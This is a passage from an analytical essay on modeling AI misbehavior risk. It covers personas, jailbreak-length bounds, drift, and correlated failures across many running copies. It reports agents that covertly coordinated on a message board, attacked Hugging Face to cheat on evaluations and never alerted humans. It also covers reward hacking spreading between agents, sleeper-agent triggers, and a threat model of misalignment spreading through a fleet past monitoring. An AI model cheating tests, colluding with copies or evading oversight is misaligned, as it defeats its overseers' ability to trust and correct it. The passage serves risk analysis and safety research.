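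θ(W, C) = Σₖ P(K = k | W, C) P(Y = 1 | K = k, C).

The context appears in both factors because it affects which persona the model takes on and what that persona can do. Even a malicious character can't sabotage code in a conversation about recipes. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes this in its definition, under which a persona predicts behavior only together with the situation.

The weights appear only in the first factor, so using the formula means assuming that a persona behaves the same way whichever weights produce it. This assumption is harmless when studying a single model. It is doubtful when comparing models, because fine-tuning can cause the persona-model collapse that Costa and Vicente described, and a persona in one model may have no exact counterpart in another.

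### When does the persona variable matter?

Suppose that a bad persona can arise by chance in any context:

- Mechanism D: in every episode, there is a 1% chance that the model takes on a bad persona and keeps it to the end. The bad persona lies to the user in 10% of its episodes, and the usual persona never lies.

The model then lies in 1 episode in 1,000, whatever the context. Mechanism C, pure chance, also gives the same rate in every context, so no number of reruns can distinguish the two if the analyst records only whether the model lied. The analyst can sum out K without losing information.

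That changes when the analyst records a second kind of misbehavior. Suppose the bad persona also sabotages code in 10% of its episodes, independently of whether it lies. About 100 episodes in a million would contain both a lie and sabotage. If lies and sabotage each occurred independently in 1 in 1,000 episodes, only about 1 episode in a million would contain both. The table also includes a version of mechanism B in which a trigger, present in 1% of contexts, always produces the same bad persona.

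| After the model has lied once, chance of sabotage | B: trigger brings on the persona | D: persona arises by chance | C: pure chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same episode | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| In a new episode on the same context | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| In a new episode on a new context | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Under mechanism D, lying and sabotage have a correlation of 0.099 within an episode and zero between episodes. A persona that arises by chance therefore adds a separate level between the context and the individual act.

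In mechanism B the context fully determines the persona, so the context level can already account for the link. K can still save work, because one hidden quantity may predict many kinds of behavior. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests a similar idea. For each case, its statistical model assumes one hidden belief behind a language model's responses to several instructions. It estimates that belief from the responses to all but one instruction, then predicts the remaining response. An analyst could test a persona variable in the same way, by checking whether lies in a run help predict sabotage.

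K also has to stay in the model if someone can measure or change it. Lu and colleagues did both. They limited how far a model's activations could move from the Assistant end of their axis, and pushed them back when they passed the limit. With the best settings, this reduced harmful responses to role-playing attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. They chose the settings partly by their results on these same tests, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic. But the prompts and weights were the same with and without the limit, which is good evidence that something between context and behavior caused much of the harm.

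### A mixture of two components

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, worked out how a text can change the probability of a bad persona. They wrote a model's probability distribution over texts as a mixture:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before the model has read anything. (This α has nothing to do with the parameter of the beta distribution.)

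The mixture applies to whole texts rather than to each sentence separately, so what the model has already read affects what it will write. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the bad component after a text s are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

A text that the bad component would be more likely to produce raises the odds. Suppose s consists of n sentences typical of the bad component, and that each adds about β to the logarithm of the ratio. When α is small, the log odds are then roughly

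−log(1/α) + βn.

β measures how strongly one sentence distinguishes the two components. In the formal version, it is a lower bound on the average log ratio per sentence, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Converting the log odds to a probability gives

P(bad component) = 1/(1 + e^(log(1/α) − βn)).

This is an S-shaped curve that reaches one half when n = log(1/α)/β.

From experiments with Llama models, now several generations old, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at between 18 and 30 and β at between 5 and 20. With log(1/α) = 18 and β = 6, the switch comes at three sentences:

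| Sentences typical of the bad component | Log odds | Probability of the bad component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −18 | 1 in 66 million |
| 1 | −12 | 1 in 163,000 |
| 2 | −6 | 1 in 404 |
| 3 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 6 | 99.75% |

Every sentence multiplies the odds by about 400, but the first two have almost no visible effect.

This makes the risk across a fleet very sensitive to what the contexts contain. Suppose that 1 context in 500 includes three such sentences, the rest include none, and the bad component always misbehaves. Then 1 episode in 1,000 involves misbehavior. Removing one sentence from each of those contexts would lower the rate to about 1 in 200,000, while adding one would only double it. The account also supports using the logit-normal distribution, because if the total evidence for the bad persona is normally distributed across contexts, so are the log odds.

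#### What the theorem proves

Wolf and colleagues' main theorem is an existence result. They score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and make three assumptions. The bad component has some weight, however small. Its average score is at most γ, a negative number, after any prompt. And the two components remain distinguishable by more than β per sentence, on average, however much text typical of the bad component has come before. Under these assumptions, for any margin ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, with a length of at most

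(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)/β

sentences. In the example, with ε = 0.1, that is 3.6, so four sentences are enough.

So training that makes a bad persona extremely rare without removing it cannot guarantee good behavior on every input. In the example, reducing α by a factor of 400 would delay the switch by only one sentence. But a risk estimate depends on how often such a prompt occurs in ordinary use, which the theorem does not address. A model could satisfy all the assumptions and never receive such a prompt in a billion episodes.

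The researchers acknowledge several limits. Nobody can extract the true components from a real model, so their experiments used separately trained models as stand-ins. The theorem covers only the next sentence and assumes that every sentence has a correct score. If the components become harder to distinguish as the text grows, the formula for the required length may no longer hold. The researchers also leave open how well a real model breaks down into such components.

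Their experiments fit the S-curve. The average behavior of Llama 2 13B chat on one trait, agreeableness, changed at about the length the fitted values predicted, roughly three sentences. A standard prompt asking for good behavior delayed the change by about one sentence. In theory, a model's own replies can also delay it, since each well-behaved reply is evidence for the good component.

The fitted β was about five times smaller for the model before alignment training. Wolf and colleagues suggest that this training may make bad behavior rarer but also more distinct, which would lower α and raise β. These changes have opposite effects on when the model switches. If log(1/α) tripled while β grew fivefold, the switch would come after 40% fewer sentences. This conjecture is based on two traits in one model family, and the stand-ins make it hard to check.

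### Belief dynamics

In Wolf and colleagues' formula, the tenth sentence counts as much as the first. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, first released in November 2025, let each new piece of evidence count for less than the one before. They also put context and steering into the same formula:

log odds of the persona = b + am + cN^(1 − d).

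N is the number of examples of the persona in the context, and m is the strength of steering toward it. The other four quantities come from fitting the formula to data: b is the starting log odds, a is the effect of steering, c is the effect of examples, and d is how quickly extra examples lose their effect. On this view, examples are evidence about which persona the model should enact, and steering changes the starting odds.

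The main experiments used the small open model Llama-3.1-8B and five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 questions asking whether the model would make a given statement. The answer that fit the persona was "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half, so a model couldn't match the persona just by agreeing. The context contained up to 128 earlier exchanges with answers that fit the persona. The researchers then measured the probability of another such answer at various steering strengths.

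The probability rose along an S-curve, and steering shifted the curve left or right. On held-out data, predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples it took for the persona to become more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97. Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B gave similar results.

A small change in the starting odds can move the crossover point a long way. If d is 0.5, halving the starting deficit cuts the number of examples needed by three quarters. A test on short contexts could miss that change, because the persona would remain unlikely in all of them.

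These correlations are impressive, but the test was narrow. The researchers held out some steering strengths and predicted them from the others, so the formula mostly had to fill gaps in a smooth pattern. It fits averages better than individual responses, and it covers only one persona against everything else. Results no longer followed the curve when steering was very strong, and in some other models steering had no clear effect. The formula also treats the probability of an answer that fits the persona as the probability of the persona itself, so it can't show whether a model that gives psychopathic answers to a questionnaire would also sabotage code.

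*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) looks for the same process inside the network. It represents a model's internal state as a weighted blend of persona patterns and tracks the weights as the context fills with statements from one persona. The final weight on the matching pattern averaged 0.96 across three personas. This supports the idea that models accumulate evidence about personas. It doesn't show that they follow Bayes' rule, because we don't know a trained model's starting odds over personas and have no correct answer to compare the weights with.

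### How noise can harden into a persona

The Bayesian formulas treat text a user wrote and text the model wrote the same way, so they can show how much a chance remark by the model changes what follows.

Suppose a model starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of enacting a hostile persona. The hostile persona makes a sarcastic remark half the time, and the usual persona does so 1 time in 100. The first remark is then sarcastic about 1% of the time, and about 95% of those sarcastic remarks come from the usual persona by chance. A sarcastic first remark raises the probability of the hostile persona to 4.8% and the chance that the next remark is sarcastic to 3.3%. After two sarcastic remarks in a row, these probabilities rise to 71% and 36%, even if the usual persona produced both remarks.

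Cleo Nardo argued in the 2023 essay *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* that bad personas tend to take over eventually. The title refers to the villainous counterpart of the video-game hero Luigi. A good character would almost never do something terrible, so one terrible act practically rules it out. But good behavior never quite rules out a bad character, because a bad character may pretend to be good. Nardo conjectured that a conversation can therefore switch to a bad persona but not back, and pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which turned rude in several published conversations and wasn't seen to become polite again.

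This asymmetry doesn't imply a trend toward bad personas. In the example, an ordinary remark occurs 99% of the time and halves the probability of the hostile persona, from 0.1% to 0.05%. The rare large increases and the frequent small decreases cancel exactly, leaving an average of 0.1%. The same is true of any model that updates by Bayes' rule on text it has sampled from its own mixture. The runs separate into good and bad ones, but the expected share of bad runs stays the same. If misbehavior becomes more common as episodes get longer, the cause must be something else, such as the user's messages, lost context, or a model that gives its own past behavior too much weight.

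There is good evidence that some models repeat their own mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total over many turns, looking up each number in a list they were given. The researchers then replaced some earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Using larger models didn't fix this. Because the researchers controlled the history, the errors in it must have caused the drop in accuracy.

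The Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes such models less likely to continue a pattern, or that removing the reasoning from earlier turns weakens the influence of those turns. Arithmetic mistakes are also very different from malice. The result shows how a persona could become entrenched, but it does not show that harmful personas often become entrenched this way.

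Commercial models vary a lot in their susceptibility to earlier mistakes in a conversation. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared accuracy on spatial reasoning problems with and without two earlier mistakes in the assistant's turns. The problems Gemini 2.5 Pro usually got right without the mistakes tended to be the ones it got right with them (correlation 0.73). The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 0.13 for GPT-4.1, so a model may fail a problem it usually solves if the conversation contains earlier mistakes.

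An agent's early mistake can persist in the transcript and in the files or systems the agent has changed. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that earlier experiments couldn't separate these effects because they used invented histories with no environment. As its title indicates, removing a mistake from the record can make matters worse if its consequences remain. A persona variable covers only the effect of the transcript. If an agent has deleted the security logs, for example, they are still missing after it returns to its usual persona.

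### Drift as a Markov chain

In the mixture account, the hidden persona K stays fixed during an episode, and only the evidence about it changes. To represent persona drift, K must be able to change between turns. The simplest way to allow this is a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. The chain here has two states, the assistant persona and anything else.

Suppose that the model leaves the assistant persona with probability l on each turn, and returns with probability r once it is away. If every episode starts in the assistant persona, the share that is away after t turns is

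l/(l + r) × [1 − (1 − l − r)^t].

With l = 0.2% and r = 5%, the shares are:

| Turns | Share of episodes away from the assistant persona |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 3.8% |

These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real model. The share levels off just above 3.8%, where departures and returns balance. An absence lasts 20 turns on average, and about 18% of episodes include at least one within 100 turns.

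In a single-turn test, the model is away in 0.2% of episodes. At turn 100, the share is about 19 times as high. More single-turn tests would give a more precise estimate of l but no information about r. If r, the chance of returning, were 0.5% instead of 5%, a single-turn test would give the same result, but 14% of episodes would be away at turn 100. If the model never returned, as Nardo's conjecture implies, the share would be 18%.

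In the running example, suppose the model misbehaves on half of the turns it spends away and never otherwise. Then 1 in 1,000 one-turn episodes goes wrong. An analyst who assumed that every turn carried this risk independently would expect about 9.5% of 100-turn episodes to go wrong. In fact about 17% would, with an average of about nine bad turns in each bad episode. The analyst would underestimate the number of bad episodes by a factor of less than two, but the number of bad turns by a factor of about 16.

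#### Does real behavior follow such a chain?

Simple chains can predict averages well. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) used one to describe how models change their answers to math questions over repeated turns. The chain's predictions of accuracy at turn 10 were off by 0.38% for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.76% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The paper did not test changes in persona.

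Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, studied behaviors closer to persona: made-up facts, refusals, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They gave three open models series of related questions and recorded whether each answer showed the behavior. They then added two probabilities: the probability that the behavior occurs again after a turn that showed it, and the probability that it stays absent after a turn that didn't. The sum is 1 if the previous turn makes no difference. It averaged 1.31 and was highest for refusals, at nearly 1.6.

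Some of that persistence may come from the questions. The researchers had put similar questions next to each other, so a model could refuse twice in a row simply because both questions deserved a refusal. The carryover largely disappeared when they shuffled the topics, but that result fits equally well with a persona that depends on a coherent conversation. In a better test, they held the question fixed and compared Llama-3.1-8B's answers after different previous turns. The sums then ranged from 1.03 to 1.20 and averaged about 1.10. The comparison is rough because it covers one model and a selected set of questions, but it suggests that carryover is real and that similar questions produced much of the original effect.

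Two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had sums between 0.99 and 1.40 on the four usable sets of questions. The average of 1.31 implies that a turn's influence fades quickly. In a two-state chain with that sum, each further turn multiplies that influence by 0.31, so about 3% remains after three turns, compared with 85% in the illustrative drift chain.

However, visible behavior is an imperfect sign of a hidden persona. A hostile persona may say something harmless, which makes the persona look as though it has changed when it hasn't. Simhi and colleagues also found that behavior two and three turns back had some influence beyond that of the latest turn. A simple chain, in which each turn's visible behavior depends only on the previous turn's, would not produce this pattern. A hidden state would, but so would direct influence from older messages, since the model can read the whole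 transcript.

A chain with fixed probabilities is also too simple because, as Lu and colleagues found, the persona depends heavily on the user's latest message. A more realistic chain would make l and r depend on that message. With fixed probabilities, a chain fitted to coding sessions would underestimate drift in conversations about personal problems.

### Are there separate personas at all?

The number of personas in such a model is largely arbitrary. Wolf and colleagues point out that an analyst can divide any set of components into two groups and get a two-component mixture. An analyst can therefore always write down a mixture with a "good" and a "bad" persona, and doing so is no evidence that the language model contains two characters. The substantive assumption is that the groups behave differently enough, for long enough, to be worth separating. Analysts should add personas only if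 they improve predictions on new episodes.

The data may also be insufficient to identify the personas. With one yes-or-no outcome per episode, a bad persona that appears in 1% of episodes and misbehaves in 10% of them looks the same as one that appears in 0.1% and always misbehaves. Measuring two kinds of behavior is still not enough, because a model with two personas then has five unknowns (how common the bad persona is, and a rate for each behavior under each persona), but the data provide only three independent numbers. Three behaviors give seven unknowns and seven numbers, which is usually just enough if the behaviors are independent once the persona is known. Even then, the analyst can't tell from the statistics which persona to call "bad".

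One solution is to define the personas in advance. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) does this for human users. It starts with a list of personas written with the help of language models, then calculates how likely a new user is to belong to each. This is a form of latent class analysis, which has a long history in statistics. The labels have clear meanings, and the calculations are simple. But the method assumes that the list represents people well. A risk model built this way would assign an unforeseen dangerous persona to whichever description it most resembled.

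The strongest objection is that personas may not form classes. In the three models that Lu and colleagues studied, it took 4 to 19 dimensions to account for 70% of the variation among roles. The dimensions other than the Assistant Axis were harder to interpret and less similar across models. *PersonaManifold* (2026) estimates 15 to 23 dimensions in three smaller models, and finds that professional personas such as teachers and doctors form dense clusters, while fictional characters do not. Classes may therefore describe ordinary working roles reasonably well, but not the stranger characters that matter most for risk. *Where is the Mind?* likewise concludes that the structure of persona space doesn't supply discrete targets.

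The hidden variable can be continuous instead. If z is the model's position in persona space, the sum over personas becomes an integral:

θ(W, C) = ∫ P(Y = 1 | z, C) p(z | W, C) dz.

*R²A* (2026), which describes a method for training models to follow a persona, uses a similar formula that separates the selection of a continuous persona state from the behavior that state produces over a whole task. A continuous variable can still produce sudden changes in behavior. When Bigelow and colleagues increased steering smoothly, the answers switched along an S-curve, so an abrupt switch is not good evidence for separate classes.

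A single axis would not be enough to model risk, however, because distance from the Assistant doesn't distinguish an angel from a demon. The model would need at least one more dimension for how harmful the character is.

For most risk estimates, a good compromise is to draw one number per episode that raises or lowers the log odds of every kind of misbehavior in it. This requires no list of personas and no labels. The analyst can drop the number if it varies very little between episodes on the same context, which may well happen, since there is so far little evidence that personas vary much between runs of the same context. In long episodes, the number should be able to change from turn to turn, because there is considerably better evidence that personas change within an episode.

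## What does the middle level change when many copies run at once?

A context level can make incidents happen all together rather than one at a time, depending on how many copies share a context. It doesn't change the expected number of incidents.

Suppose 1,000 copies each run one episode on the same day. Under all three mechanisms in the running example, the average number of incidents, meaning episodes that go wrong, is one. Under C, where every episode has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. Under A, that chance is only about 1%, because the weights are probably good and no copy misbehaves. If the weights are bad, about 100 copies misbehave.

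Under B, where 1% of contexts contain a trigger, the chance of an incident depends on which copies share a context. If all 1,000 copies share one, either all of them get the trigger or none do, and the figures are the same as under A. If the copies run in ten batches of 100, each with its own context, the chance of an incident is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. If every copy has its own context, the chance is 63%, as under C.

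| Mechanism | Chance of at least one incident | Average number of incidents, if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 100 |
| B, one context for all copies | 1% | 100 |
| B, ten batches with a context each | About 10% | About 10 |
| B, a separate context for every copy | 63% | 1.6 |
| C | 63% | 1.6 |

The variance shows how sharing works in general. If N copies run in batches of m that share a context, the variance of the number of incidents under B is

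Nμ(1 − μ)[1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where μ is the average rate and ρ is the intraclass correlation by context, which is 0.099 here. Survey statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. It is 1 when every copy has its own context, about 11 for batches of 100, and 100 when all the copies share a context. In that last case, the failure rate of 1,000 copies is as variable as that of ten independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.01, which looks negligible, would multiply the variance by 11 in a batch of 1,000.

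In practice, copies often share parts of their contexts, such as a customer's system prompt, an updated software library or today's date. The planted trigger in *Sleeper Agents* was the year. If a model like that reads the date in its system prompt, every copy encounters the trigger on the same New Year's Day. In the August 2026 essay *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson adds two more examples, the codebase that most of an AI company's agents work in and any very popular website. If something in that codebase or website makes agents misbehave, it could affect all the agents using it at once.

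### A year of shared contexts

Suppose the fleet runs for 365 days, with all 1,000 copies sharing a new context each day, and the company can't handle 50 simultaneous incidents.

| Mechanism | What the year looks like | Chance of a day with 50 or more incidents |
|---|---|---|
| A | No incidents at all (99%), or about 100 every day (1%) | About 1% |
| B | Typically three or four days with about 100 incidents each, and none on the other days | 97% |
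| C | About one incident a day | Practically zero |

A and B give the same figures for a single day, but over a year a very bad day is unlikely under A and almost certain under B. Under A, the risk stays at 1% because training draws the weights only once, and weights that are good on the first day are still good on the last. Under B, the fleet draws a new context every day and faces a new 1% risk each time, so the chance of at least one very bad day in a year is 1 − 0.99^365, or 97%. Under C, the incidents are independent, and 50 of them almost never fall on the same day.

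If there is only a 10% chance that training left a trigger in the weights, and that trigger would appear in 10% of contexts, the chance of at least one very bad day rises to 10% within a few weeks. It stays there because it can't exceed the chance that the weights contain a trigger.

If the fleet is split into ten batches, each with its own context every day, incidents occur on about 1 day in 10 instead of 1 in 100. But the chance that the year includes a day with 50 or more incidents falls from 97% to less than 1 in 10,000, because several batches would have to meet the trigger on the same day. Splitting the fleet therefore helps a company that can cope with ten incidents in a day but not with a hundred. It doesn't help a company for which every incident does the same harm, since the expected number is 365 a year either way.

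### Redundant software and reactor pumps

Engineers met this problem when they tried to make systems safer by duplicating parts. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) derived a formula, E[θ]² + Var(θ), for the chance that two redundant programs both fail. Under mechanism B, it gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that two copies on the same context both misbehave, which is 100 times the chance if they misbehaved independently. For three copies the ratio is 10,000, and each further copy multiplies it by another 100.

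Running three copies on a task and following the majority therefore helps much less than one might expect. Under C, at least two of the three misbehave about 3 times in a million. Under B, they do so 280 times in a million, less than a fourfold improvement on the 1,000 in a million for a single copy. If the trigger is deterministic, as in the disk cleanup example, all three copies delete the logs and the vote doesn't help. If the trigger makes misbehavior more likely than not, but not certain, a vote increases the risk. For example, if each copy misbehaves 60% of the time in those contexts, a majority does so 65% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee likewise derived a condition under which several programs are a better choice than one.

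Testing can undermine redundancy too. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, which builds on their work, examines how debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs less diverse. A company that uses two different language models, hoping they won't fail together, has a similar problem if it has put both through the same tests, because the remaining faults may be in the same untested places.

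Nuclear engineers use the term common-cause failure for a single event that disables several parts meant to back one another up. In aviation, a plane once crashed because one mode of vibration damaged all three parts of a triply redundant system. The binomial failure rate model is one way to estimate the risk in a power plant. It assumes that each component, such as a pump, can fail by itself, and that shocks also arrive at random and give every component the same chance of failing. A shock that disables all of them is called lethal.

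Mechanism B is a model of this kind, in which the trigger is the shock. If a shock arrives on a share τ of days and makes each of n copies misbehave with probability q, while copies misbehave with probability p₀ on other days, the chance of at least k incidents in a day is

(1 − τ) × P[Bin(n, p₀) ≥ k] + τ × P[Bin(n, q) ≥ k].

Bin(n, p) is the number of incidents among n copies that each misbehave with probability p. In the running example, p₀ is zero, τ is 1% and q is 10%. Disk cleanup would be a lethal shock that occurs on 1 day in 1,000.

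This model is useful because it separates how often shocks occur from the share of copies each one affects. If shocks occurred on 10% of days but affected only 1% of copies, the average would still be 1 in 1,000, but a typical day with a shock would have about 10 incidents, and a day with 50 would almost never occur.

A fleet differs from a power plant in two ways. A plant may have three or four pumps for the same job, so the number that fail in a shock varies a lot, whereas in a fleet of 1,000 copies the number that fail is nearly always between 70 and 130. Engineers can also estimate how often shocks occur from several decades of records from many plants, but a new model has no such record.

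### When copies write one another's contexts

In all these calculations, the contexts come from outside the fleet. But copies can also write parts of one another's contexts, and then misbehavior in one copy can raise the risk in others.

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Some discovered that they could leave each other messages on an internal server. Two researchers from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them took part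 in the attack, mainly to learn how the tests were scored so that they could cheat. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were no more than 3.5% of them. But they were heavily concentrated. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them (at least 480) took part. If each had joined independently with a probability of 3.5%, about 19 would have.

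Most of that contrast comes from opportunity, since an agent that never found the board could hardly join an attack that other agents organized there. Selection also contributes. METR found that the agents on the board had usually received a task that was impossible to solve as intended, and had started looking for ways to cheat before they found the board. OpenAI's technical report gives no joining rate to compare with the 90%, but it also supports a role for selection. It found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as a solved one. Agents that were allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part.

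Anderson concludes that these agents may have been unusually easy to influence, since the board helped justify what they were already doing. The 90% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how a typical copy would respond to the same messages.

Selection can't explain the timing, however. About 20% of the agents on the board were involved in work against Hugging Face before one of them found a way in and shared it. Within hours, more than 90% were involved. These were largely the same agents on the same tasks, so the difference was the information in their contexts. It is less clear whether the messages gave them a motive or only the means. Most already wanted to cheat, and the discovery gave them a promising way to do it. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scoring program, while 21 mentioned helping their peers or something similar. At least one agent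 treated the others' behavior as a reason, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The agents also failed just as uniformly to raise an alarm. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. If each of the 1,200 agents on the board had had an independent 1% chance of reporting the attack, the chance that none would report it would have been about 1 in 170,000. So a company can't count on one honest copy among a thousand to give a warning. The silence may be partly because the agents had no obvious way to contact anyone. By contrast, 24 agents in the DeepMind swarm did object to the cheating around them.

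These counts are approximate. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read and classify them, and they caught the copies making several errors. The totals for the board and the attack are probably more reliable than the classification of motives.

The incident also led OpenAI to measure how much the context matters. In preliminary tests, the system prompt and software from its coding product could cut a model's tendency to break into systems outside its task to less than 1% of the level under the simpler prompts used in research. Because every copy shares this part of the context, including it or leaving it out changes the risk for all of them at once.

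### Experiments on how cheating spreads

An experiment can avoid the selection problem by choosing at random which agents see a cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the test, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it. In most experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions.

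Working alone, agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The jump from 7% to 94% overstates the effect of the teammate, because the team instructions also included a sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. That sentence alone led 30 out of 68 solitary agents to cheat. A later experiment kept the instructions the same and changed only the number of accepted cheats in the record:

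| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

This is strong evidence that one copy's misbehavior can cause another's, because neither the weights nor the task changed. But the effect depends on the weights. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained one. Vaid also mentions a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so Opus 5.5's behavior here may not extend to other settings.

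As in the Hugging Face attack, it is hard to separate permission from method, because a successful cheat also shows how to cheat. Permission clearly matters, since the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Method seems to matter too. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. A safeguard that catches the first incident may therefore fail to prevent the second if other copies can still read the evidence.

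The cheating habit lasted within a conversation but mostly did not carry over to a new agent. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation. Of those that had seen no cheat on the first problem, 32% did. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, barely more than the 32%.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbors. In every network, one agent was set to cheat in every round and 64 were set to submit honest code. Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share that cheated on the first of two problems rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. On the second problem, no agent copied the cheat in 3,055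 attempts.

The networks are weaker evidence than the experiments with planted records. In the first round after the planted cheat, 11% of the other agents cheated, or about 21 per network, but only six could see the planted cheater. Most of the early cheating must therefore have started in some other way. In a separate experiment where the record showed no cheating, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none when the record was empty. Seeing others fail may also explain some of the growth in cheating across rounds.

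Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by speaking up early. When agents could see one cheater and the record had no labels, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning in the team chat cut that to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. In another experiment, 20% of warned agents cheated when the record had no labels, but 82% did when it marked the cheat as accepted.

### Could misalignment spread through a deployed fleet?

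Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that something much worse than cheating on a programming test could spread in the same way: consistent adversarial misalignment, in which a model works against its developers across most of its contexts. Researchers have usually expected this to come from training, but the paper argues that a fleet could also reach that state after release, starting from weights that are harmless in nearly every context.

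The argument has three steps. First, a copy might take on a dangerous long-term goal in some rare context that no test included, such as an unusually ambitious real-world task. Second, a copy with such a goal has a reason to spread it, because success is more likely if more copies work toward it. Third, the copy could spread the goal by leaving traces in a codebase or on the internet, or by changing the prompts and memory files that other copies read. Redwood's example of a trait spreading through public text is the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X.

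This route may require less skill than hiding a bad goal throughout training. A model that is misaligned from the start has to conceal its aims in every test, but one that becomes misaligned only in rare contexts passes without concealing anything because those contexts don't come up. Redwood Research considers this the most plausible way for consistent adversarial misalignment to arise in the near future, but still thinks it quite unlikely with current models, which are too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning.

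In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers this possibility unlikely for much the same reason. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic's main argument is that the model isn't good enough at making long-term plans and carrying them out in secret, so people would soon notice. Anthropic wrote that getting around its monitoring seemed beyond the "carefulness and strategic competence usually displayed" by the model. Redwood largely agrees, but objects that Anthropic doesn't return to the issue in its overall assessment, which treats the model's motives at the start of deployment as representative of what follows. In April, as Redwood notes elsewhere, Anthropic concluded that the model had no unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk. Even if that was true of every copy in the tests, copies could still behave differently after reading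 one another's work.

The Hugging Face incident suggests that agents' poor stealth is reassuring only if someone is monitoring them closely enough to catch them. The agents made little effort to hide from people, yet the attack ran from July 11 to July 13, and OpenAI didn't connect it with its own agents until July 20. Misbehavior spread through hundreds of copies without any of them needing a careful secret plan. But this happened in a test environment that lacked many of the safeguards OpenAI uses for its products. OpenAI believes that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

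The incident offers less support for Redwood's second step, that ambitious goals will spread because they benefit from more helpers. As Anderson points out, the agents never pursued anything more ambitious than cheating on their evaluation. Anderson also cites a study by Papadopoulos and colleagues on ideas that spread between agents, which found that the risk is currently easy to reduce.

Redwood Research argues that as models become more capable, a company has less reason to conclude that its next model probably won't spread misalignment just because previous ones never did, since better planning and hacking are what would make deliberate spread possible. A successful attempt might also come without many failed ones before it, because a copy with a long-term goal might wait for a good opportunity. Anderson finds Anthropic's later risk report, from August 2026, generally thoughtful about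 context-dependent misalignment, but thinks it underestimates the chance of very widespread failures in the places where they would do the most harm.

### What spread does to the risk model

If copies read each other's work, one episode's outcome becomes part of another's context. This violates the three-level model's assumption that contexts come from a fixed distribution, and the trigger mass τ can grow while the fleet is running.

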